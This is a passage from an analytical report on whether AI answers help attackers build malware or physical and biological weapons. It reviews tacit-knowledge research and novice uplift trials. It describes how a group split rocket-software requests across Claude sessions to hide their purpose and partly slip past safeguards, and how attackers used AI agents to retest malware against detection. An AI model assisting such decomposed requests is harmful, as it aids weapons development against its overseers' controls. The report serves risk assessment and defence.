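The gardener's weather station needs a program and a box, and mistakes in the program are easier to find and fix. If she misspells a command, the program stops at once and prints the number of the faulty line, so she can correct it and run the program again for free. If she seals the box badly, she finds out when the first heavy rain stops the readings, perhaps weeks later. By then the water has ruined the circuit board, and it could have come in through the lid, the seal or the hole for the cable.

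An attacker who joins AI answers into a harmful program mostly faces problems like the misspelt command, while one who uses them to build a physical weapon faces many more like the leaking box.

### Five differences

| | Software | Physical weapon |
|---|---|---|
| How soon an error shows | Usually within minutes of running the program | Often weeks or months later, when other work depends on it |
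| How clearly it shows its cause | Often with a message that names the faulty part | Often only as a product that doesn't work |
| What a retry costs | Almost nothing | Materials, time, and a risk of injury or discovery |
| Whether parts have standard interfaces | Many do, and the computer rejects a bad fit | Some do, but many depend on local conditions |
| Whether others can copy the finished product | Exactly, at once and for free | Only by making it again |

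The share of errors an integrator notices depends largely on how soon and how clearly they show. By the checking formula, the larger that share, the more likely he is to finish a long project.

The attacker also has to find out which part is faulty. Suppose it is one of 20 and nothing indicates which. A programmer can usually run half of the parts without the others, see whether the fault is still there, and keep halving the remaining candidates. This takes at most five tests, or 15 minutes if each test takes three minutes. Someone who can test only the complete product, and has to replace one part at a time, needs about ten tests on average, which would take about ten months at a month per test.

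A model's mistakes are also easier to identify in software than in physical work. If a model invents a command, the computer returns an error naming it. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a problem that arose while researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States were preparing a small trial with laboratory novices. An early version of their AI assistant kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none, which caused a lot of confusion. A person new to a machine can't easily tell whether the instruction is wrong, the machine is the wrong model, or they have overlooked something.

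Frequent retries can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who tries every three minutes for a day has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who tries once a month for a year has an 11% chance.

Standard interfaces prevent many errors where parts connect. They also help the gardener, since manufacturers print a sensor's voltage on its data sheet. Secret weapons programmes benefit less. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies such programmes at George Mason University, writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that export controls force them to buy equipment from many sources. The pieces may not fit together, and making them fit takes further research, which exposes gaps in the buyers' knowledge.

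Software can be copied, so fewer attackers have to recombine the answers successfully. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 2% chance of joining the pieces correctly. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 87%. That attacker can give a finished program to the other 99 the same day, but if the product is a physical weapon, he can give them instructions and each of them still has to build one.

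These tendencies have many exceptions. For example, a program that stores the wrong temperature can run for months without showing an error, while a device with its battery in backwards fails immediately.

### When the target defends itself

An attacker can easily test code on his own computer, but in an actual intrusion it has to work on somebody else's system, which he can't fully inspect and whose owners may be watching. If he gets no response, the program may have failed, a defence may have blocked it, or the defenders may have noticed him and be waiting to see what he does next.

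Retries also stop being free, because each failure can alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. His overall chance S is the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of failing unnoticed and being back where he started:

S = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × S

This gives S = 1/3. If the attacker could fail any number of times without being noticed, he would almost certainly succeed eventually. Breaking into a well-watched network is therefore more like a physical project than it appears in the table. A tool also becomes less useful the more it is used, because defenders who find a copy can study it and fix the weakness it depends on.

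Attackers can regain some of the advantage by testing against defences before they attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that the company links to Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malicious programs and treated each detection like an error message, altering and rebuilding the program in response. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond. Such testing works only against defences that the attacker can observe, and a security product is easier to observe than an alert employee.

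In software, too, the ability to join the pieces still sets some attackers apart. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, so it may not represent the most careful attackers.

### Knowledge that people could not write down

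The best-known argument that physical weapons resist recombination comes from sociology. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends on knowledge embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense become uninvented, even if every physics textbook survived. Building them again would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

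MacKenzie and Spinardi recount the history for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published the same year. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, at first expected the design work to be simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

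The Soviet Union and Britain then tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to reproduce the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several British scientists had worked on the original, and its bomb differed significantly from the American one.

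The four years reflect both the need for tacit knowledge and, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the massive effort of producing nuclear material in a country devastated by war. Their interviews with American designers are more direct evidence that tacit knowledge matters. By the 1990s the weapons laboratories had put much of their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines, and only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained. The designers insisted that human judgement was still necessary, though they had an interest in believing that no program could replace them.

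MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa partly did so. This matters for misuse because an attacker may not need the reliability an air force demands.

Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, a California weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. They produced a design, which is a good counterexample to the idea that design always requires an apprenticeship, but the task ended before anyone had to build anything. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a nation needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will to have one, including processing plants, specialists in materials and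 electronics, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and somewhere to test the result. A language model can give advice about all of these but can't supply any of them.

### A complete recipe and five years of work

Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of biological weapons, with identifying the need for tacit knowledge in making them. He also notes that an American commission predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack had happened by then. This fits the view that such weapons are hard to make, but it could also be because very few people had tried.

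Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, from technicians to managers. Drawing on those interviews in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that biology depends even more on experience than nuclear physics does. The raw material is alive and reacts to how people handle it and to conditions in the room that nobody thinks to record. Biologists sometimes say their cells look happy but can't tell a beginner exactly what they are seeing. Skill with one organism also carries over poorly to another, so a programme that switches organisms after its first choice fails has to learn much of the work again.

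One Soviet facility began with some of the country's leading civilian experts, who still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American scientists said their programme, which had no such teachers, took about two decades before they felt they knew enough. These figures come from memory, and "knowing enough" is subjective, but both groups had far more training and support than a lone attacker would.

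Her clearest example of failed assembly is a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. An institute in Russia that had already developed the weapon sent the plant extensive written procedures and samples. The plant's staff couldn't reproduce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the procedures to the plant's equipment, its surroundings and its staff's knowledge took another three years of experiments. It took five years to achieve production, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

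Stepnogorsk had almost everything an attacker hopes to get from a model. The answers came from people who had done the work and knew its purpose, nobody refused a question, and the state paid. Even so, it was hard to make an answer that was correct in one place work in another. This delayed the plant for a long time, though it did eventually succeed.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that part of what the visitors brought belonged to them as a team. People who work together develop a shared way of doing things that no single member fully knows, and it tends to disappear when they separate. On her account, no one in a successful programme ever held the whole plan, which is a serious problem for the idea of an integrator who does.

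Weapons programmes also have to join stages that call for different skills, and a biological agent that survives one stage can fail at the next. In its chapter titles, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) describes the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration". An earlier article by the same author, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), reports that the same organisational and human obstacles held back South Africa's programme and that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Secrecy made these obstacles worse, because people who must hide their work share less of what they learn. An attacker who conceals his purpose from an AI model has a similar problem on a smaller scale.

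She also describes asking a former Soviet scientist whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon. He said it would be easy, so she asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he mentioned something else the group would have to know or obtain, and by the end he decided it wasn't so simple. Former American scientists changed their minds in the same way. Going through the stages of almost any job makes it sound harder, so this is weak evidence about the true difficulty. But it does suggest that experts leave out a great deal when they first describe their work, and a written answer is likely to leave out the same things.

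### Is the barrier overstated?

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research organisation, think safety assessments rely far too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they argue that what people call tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate capabilities, and that a model can put guidance on each of them into words, after which the knowledge is no longer tacit. On this view, the barrier is largely knowledge that nobody had bothered to explain.

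Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned from material on the internet, but he carried out a long and technically difficult project from planning to use. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory work needed to produce a virus. They also take earlier efforts to document such laboratory work as evidence that text can convey it. Finally, they discussed a virology test case with three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users. The earlier version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, adds that existing benchmarks overlook how much AI can help people who are already skilled.

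The man in the Norwegian case had no teacher, which counts against the strongest form of the tacit knowledge argument. But *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a scientist's commentary on the RAND paper, notes that he did more than follow instructions. His own records describe choosing between alternatives, working around practical constraints and repeatedly tracking down unexpected problems. He seems to have acquired practical skill by trial and error, as people usually do. The case shows that one determined person could develop the necessary skill alone, but it doesn't show whether better text would have spared him the practice. He didn't use an AI model, so the case isn't evidence of uplift. People who tried something similar and gave up also rarely leave such detailed records.

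Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this kind of argument defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that no one has written down yet. She agrees that some tacit knowledge is like that, but people also do things without knowing that they do them, so they can't describe them, and a model can't learn them from what people write. A beginner also can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. Even perfect advice would need adapting to the beginner's own equipment and surroundings, as the staff at Stepnogorsk found.

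Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, describe it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Brent and McKelvey's argument works well for knowledge that nobody has formulated yet, but badly for knowledge that nobody can formulate. A model trained on thousands of manuals and discussions may fill many gaps of the first kind, and unlike the Soviet procedures, it can answer follow-up questions. Neither side has a good way to measure how much of a given project depends on each kind of knowledge.

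The evidence on both sides also doesn't directly test whether beginners could build a weapon with a model's help. Brent and McKelvey checked the models' answers, but accurate instructions don't show that a beginner could carry them out. The best-documented failures in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work come from state programmes that wanted weapons in military quantities, decades before AI models existed. A small group might accept a much cruder result. The historical record is better evidence that a lack of practical skill delays people, often by years, than that it stops them altogether. Finding out how much of that time a model saves requires watching beginners do the work by hand.

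### Software for physical weapons

Some weapons require both software and physical work. A guided rocket needs an airframe, a motor and a launcher, but also a program to steer it, which an AI model can help write. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons. In four, they used it to develop weapons software or specifications, and in the other two, to buy goods with military uses or to collect information about a foreign weapon.

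The most advanced case involved a group in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers. One instance wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. They split their work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. They test-fired a rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

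The rocket had first gone through simulated flights, where errors had little consequence and the group could inspect every value. The real flight used up a rocket and left the group with a failure to explain. The fault could have been in the program, the hardware, or the way they worked together.

Banning the accounts also couldn't undo all of the group's work. Anthropic has evidence that the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude, and those tools can be copied like any other software.

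The other development cases fall at different points between software and hardware. A small group in Russia wrote software for a swarm of attack drones, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. A user in China produced 12 versions of a set of about 16 programs that analyse an opponent's air defences and rank targets. Those programs are close to a finished product, at least for an armed force that already has the aircraft and jamming equipment. Another user in China produced a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, which someone would still have to approve, build and test.

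Anthropic reports that the users in all four development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude did work that they might otherwise have hired programmers to do. This is real uplift, but none of the cases shows a beginner acquiring a weapon. The evidence also comes only from Anthropic's account of its own users. The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* reports that China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report, and that the Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to questions.

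Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports simulated tests of how well models do this sort of programming. In one test, a model had to write software that steers a small drone into a vehicle. It had 12 simulated launches per trial and could revise its program after seeing the results of each launch. Each model had five trials in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in total.

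| Model | Hits, parked and easily visible vehicle | Hits, vehicle moving at road speed | Hits, all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Kimi K3, the only model in the table that anyone can download, hit the moving vehicle once in 60 launches. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. The best model did well only in the easier settings, but it used at most 11 revisions there, and a patient user could allow hundreds.

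A simulator makes a physical problem behave like software, because launches cost nothing and the program's mistakes show up in the recorded data. But a simulator includes only the difficulties its designers thought of. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that nothing replaces hardware tests for equipment that has to work on a battlefield, and that access to materials and manufacturing remains an important constraint for now. They also write that real users have "successfully" used models for this kind of work, but given the failed rocket test, this can only mean that the users got useful software.

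### Laboratories that take written instructions

Recombining answers might become easier in biology, as it is in software, if attackers didn't have to do the laboratory work themselves. In an automated laboratory, equipment carries out a written procedure with little human help. In a contract laboratory, skilled staff do the work for paying customers. Either could let someone obtain a physical result without having the manual skill.

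Several researchers expect such changes to weaken the physical barrier. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, quotes Brent, McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who write that some people still lack access to suitable laboratories but that technological advances are breaking down such barriers. Harvard's Belfer Center expects AI models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing to together turn digital designs into physical products. It considers the lowering of informational barriers the most immediate risk. These judgements about where the technology is heading don't establish how often a person without laboratory skill could get a complete project to work this way.

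Automation would probably help most with interfaces and with finding the cause of an error. A machine performs a step the same way every time and can record what it did. If two laboratories used identical equipment, a procedure from one would need less adapting in the other. Adapting took three of the five years at Stepnogorsk. Retries would take less labour, but living material grows at its own pace, so an error that takes a week to show would still take a week. A machine will also repeat a mistaken instruction that an experienced technician might have questioned.

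Automating individual steps in a weapon's development would still leave the work of connecting them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises assessments that consider only the first stage, because later stages need different skills and can ruin earlier work. An automated laboratory that handles one stage well therefore removes one of several obstacles.

A contract laboratory offers its staff's practical skill, which written instructions can't provide. But the staff can ask what the work is for and refuse to do it. A customer who hides the purpose from them also loses the advice they could have given if they had known it.

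## What happened when novices worked from AI answers in biology?

Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a real laboratory. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed all three core tasks. This is the largest published trial of its kind, and it provides little evidence that a beginner can turn a model's answers into a finished laboratory project.

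### Eight weeks at the bench

Most of the participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions for hourly pay and a bonus for staying to the end. The researchers gave everyone a four-hour course in using AI models, then randomly assigned them to groups. The AI group could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and replies) were off. The network blocked AI tools for the other group. Neither group could ask other people for help.

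The study used five harmless tasks that together stood in for a longer process someone could misuse. For each task, participants received a goal but no procedure. They had to find out what to do, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

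The researchers split the project into tasks, but the participants had to split each task into steps themselves and combine the AI's answers into something that worked.

The table labels the core tasks "handling", "design" and "production", according to what each mainly required. The other two tasks were a warm-up and a measurement exercise.

| Task | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
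| Warm-up | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Handling (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Design (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The handling task came closest. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was larger and was significant (80% with AI, 63% without).

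### Single tasks and the whole sequence

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the full sequence of three core tasks, which four people with AI and five without it completed. Active Site explains in its summary that the chance of completing all three is the product of the chances of completing each one, so few people succeed and one or two lucky people can change the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have reversed the order.

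The product rule, however, assumes that success on each task is independent of success on the others. Under that assumption, the rates in the table would give about 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, or between one and two people in the first group and about one in the second. The actual numbers were several times higher. People who could do one task were evidently more likely to manage the others, so multiplying average success rates makes a project look harder than it is for the most able people who try it.

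Only people who had completed the handling task could attempt the production task, so anyone who finished production needed only the design task to complete the sequence. In the AI group, four of the 14 people who finished production also finished design, compared with five of nine in the internet group. AI may have helped more people finish production without helping more of them complete the whole sequence, although chance could easily produce this pattern in such small groups.

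The drop in success from single tasks to the sequence also does not quite measure how often participants failed to combine the steps. For safety, the researchers designed the tasks so that the product of one was of no use in the next, and they supplied the starting materials each time. Participants "completed the sequence" by succeeding at three separate tasks. Hong and colleagues state that nobody integrated the steps into a workflow from beginning to end. In a real project, the results would also need to fit together, so completion rates would probably be lower in both groups.

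Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

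Small gains on each task can compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The pooled estimate for the core sequence is much lower, presumably because AI users did no better on the design task and because success on one task was linked to success on the others. But the intervals include both a slightly lower chance of success with AI and a doubled one.

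The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on every step except the last one in the design task, where the separate pieces of work had to be exactly right.

### Fast answers, wrong materials

On the handling task, AI users succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The models could give them adequate step-by-step instructions.

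The design task, however, required a precise design and the correct materials, and the models often got both wrong. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to request the correct ones. The models helped novices get answers faster, but the novices still couldn't tell which answers were right.

These results don't fit a simple version of the argument that tacit knowledge keeps people from building physical weapons. Specialists usually learn the handling task by working beside someone experienced, yet 55% of the people without AI completed it. Hong and colleagues write that this was much higher than they had anticipated, although their sample-size calculation had assumed 53%. More than four fifths of each group failed to complete the design task, even though much of what made it difficult could be written down.

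Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what a healthy result looks like, which is hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped less than they had first believed, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success on the handling task, but heavier AI use did not. This was the only task with enough completions for such an analysis. Participants averaged about 115 on the test, compared with a population average of 100, so they were fairly able beginners.

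### Four times the odds on a computer

*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, which also appeared in February 2026, reports a much larger effect. Researchers mainly from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical training, did longer tasks, mostly in one condition only. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

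AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones.

For four of the eight sets of problems, the researchers also had scores from experts who worked without AI. The novices with AI beat them on three. The paper gives these figures for three of the four comparisons:

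| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had between 15 and 30. It shows that a beginner with AI and plenty of time can answer such questions about as well as a specialist with much less time, which is still remarkable for someone whose degree is in an unrelated field such as film.

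On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the average for novices with AI. Most participants (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who were completely confident in an answer were right only about 45% of the time with AI, and about 35% without. This is a serious weakness for an integrator, who can't correct a wrong piece if he is certain it is right.

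One task was more like a project, with six parts that about 15 participants worked through in order. AI made no measurable difference to their scores, which averaged 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. This is weak evidence that AI's help disappears when the work has many parts, because the researchers had given all the participants the scientific paper on which the task was based, which left the AI with less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the last section.

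### How both results can be true

Participants in the computer study only had to produce answers, while those in the laboratory also had to choose materials, carry out the work and notice when something had gone wrong. Similarly, the gardener could score far higher on an electronics exam with AI's help and still make bad solder joints.

The two studies also differed in how useful the internet was without AI. People with only the internet got about 5% of the computer problems right, which left a lot of room for AI to help. In the laboratory study, more than half of the participants without AI completed the handling task, because the internet has good demonstrations of such work.

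The two studies also counted success differently. The computer study mostly scored questions one at a time and averaged the results, while the laboratory trial's main measure gave credit only to people who had succeeded at three tasks. A model can improve many separate answers without changing how many people get everything right, especially if the improvements go to people who would still fail at the hardest part.

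*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* draws a stronger conclusion than its experiments support. It argues that AI may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge that has historically limited biological weapons. The experiments show that AI supplies expertise of the kind that tests can measure, but they involved no laboratory work. The paper calls whether its results transfer to a laboratory an urgent open question.

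### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. The laboratory task took about three days, and each day's work required a successful result from the day before. The ten participants were employees who had never done such work. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

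| First attempt | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completed day two, of those who got there | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed day three, of those who got there | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed everything | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Nearly all of the difference between the groups arose on the second day. Both groups did well on the first day, and everyone who reached the third day completed it. Whether participants finished depended on one hard stage, similar to the design task in the Boston trial.

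The result favours AI, but a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about one time in four even if AI made no difference. Experts also stepped in when volunteers got stuck, so the scores don't measure what they could do without that help. After a second attempt, four of the five AI users had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three successes for the control group, but it reports one on the first attempt and one on the second, which adds up to two.

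Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the size of the effect. They concluded that their task separated the groups poorly, because volunteers without AI could mostly complete it once they had help. They also noted that the model's replies were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. They recommend that future studies record how and where AI helps instead of aiming mainly for statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, but only larger trials can show whether the mechanisms observed in such studies change the outcome.

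### Plans on paper

AI developers have mostly tested people on planning, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. Participants write a plan for a harmful biological project, with or without AI, and experts grade it. This tests one kind of recombination, because participants have to combine many answers in a workable order, but no one carries out the plan.

Early studies found little evidence that AI helped. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI, but its participants used public models, which refused some requests. OpenAI avoided that problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by giving 50 experts and 50 students a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. AI raised the accuracy of the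 experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Later models helped novices more. According to *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, Anthropic's trials found that AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Some such trials had involved only eight to ten people. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic reported that even the best novice plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

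Anthropic has since tested 33 people with doctorates in biology, and it describes the trial in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Participants with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. However, the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

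Developers use such trials to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger protection. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model can save a capable group a lot of work without enabling it to make something new. They are a company's judgments of its own product, and they concern well-resourced groups rather than novices.

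### Nobody had to hide the goal

None of these studies tested a decomposition attack. Participants could ask the AI as many questions as they liked, tell it what they were doing and ask about their mistakes. Most had no reason to split a goal into harmless-looking parts, because either the task was harmless or the researchers had relaxed the safeguards.

| Study | What people produced | Safeguards | Did the parts have to fit together? |
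|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Physical results from separate tasks | Safety classifiers off | Within a task, but not between tasks |
| *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* | Answers and programs | On | Rarely |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | A physical result after three stages | Harmless task, so little to refuse | Yes |
| OpenAI's trial of 2024 | Written answers about a harmful project | Reduced | On paper |
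| RAND's trial of 2024 | Written plans | On | On paper |

The computer study left the ordinary safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from an automatic analysis of their written comments, so it includes people who simply didn't mention the subject. The same analysis found remarks about AI refusals from 22% of participants without AI, which suggests that its categories were rough. But accuracy probably wouldn't have tripled if refusals had been a major obstacle. It is unknown whether anyone got answers by splitting a question or just by asking it.

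The Boston trial is still relevant to split tasks, because its participants had an easier job than an attacker who has to split tasks up. They could tell the model their whole purpose, so its answers could cover problems they hadn't thought of. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to get materials in secret. If beginners gained only modestly under those conditions, beginners with the same models who had to hide their purpose would probably have gained less.

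This reasoning applies only to similar people, models and tasks. It doesn't apply to an attacker who can describe the whole goal to a capable model that won't refuse, because he doesn't need to split the task. The trials also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from splitting. A study could use a harmless project to measure this, but it would need another group whose members could ask only about isolated fragments, in separate conversations, without revealing what the fragments were for. The difference between this group's results and those of a group that could speak openly would show how much concealment hindered people.

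### Old models and nine completions

The models in the Boston trial are now more than a year old, and participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and they point to newer, specialised biology models that make fewer of the errors that hampered the design task. This is a strong objection, because those errors came from the models rather than the participants' technique. A model that produced correct designs could raise completion rates even if beginners became no more skilful, though it would be less help to anyone who failed because of poor technique.

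A more basic problem is that few participants completed the core sequence. The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete it, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result therefore counts against a very large effect from those models, but it isn't evidence that they had no effect.

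The forecasts make the result informative. METR published a commentary by one of the trial's co-authors, who writes that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. He adds that the trial established how many beginners succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. That baseline would make a gain of 15 percentage points in a later trial much easier to interpret. He proposes running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new leading models while it was in progress.

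Participants in a study also differ from people who want to cause harm. The Boston volunteers worked four hours a day, could not study the subject at home, and lost little if they failed. An attacker might spend a year on the project, recruit a helper, and learn to use AI much better than someone with four hours of training. Two fifths of the AI group, for example, never uploaded an image, though a picture may be the easiest way to ask what went wrong. But an attacker would have to find a laboratory and work in secret, and might be less able than a student at a Boston university. METR's commentary therefore leaves open whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

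### Does help to experts matter more?

Some researchers think the focus on novices misses a more dangerous group, trained biologists. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer and put a good one into practice, so getting the one or two pieces she lacks could help her more than a complete set of instructions would help a beginner.

The planning trials fit this view but do not prove it. In OpenAI's trial, AI improved experts' accuracy more than three times as much as students', but the gains were too uncertain to establish a difference. Experts in Anthropic's trial clearly improved with AI, but the trial did not include a comparable group of novices. The Boston trial supports the view indirectly, because its participants had trouble where they needed to judge the model's answers.

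But experts also have better alternatives to begin with, and there are far fewer of them. A small improvement for millions of beginners could in principle produce more successful attackers than a large one for a few thousand specialists. However, if beginners have almost no chance of finishing because they can't do the hardest stage, multiplying that chance by 1.4 changes very little.

A laboratory trial with experts would help settle the matter, but it would be harder to run. According to METR's commentary, experts are more difficult to recruit, success on new research is harder to define than success on an established procedure, and the work would need closer oversight. METR recommends starting pilot studies now.

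## What happened when people worked from AI answers in hacking exercises?

Beginners can recover from mistakes more easily in software than in laboratory work, but people using 2025 chatbots almost never finished a difficult practice attack. Novices did seem to get further with AI than they would have alone, mainly because it helped them start.

### Three practice attacks

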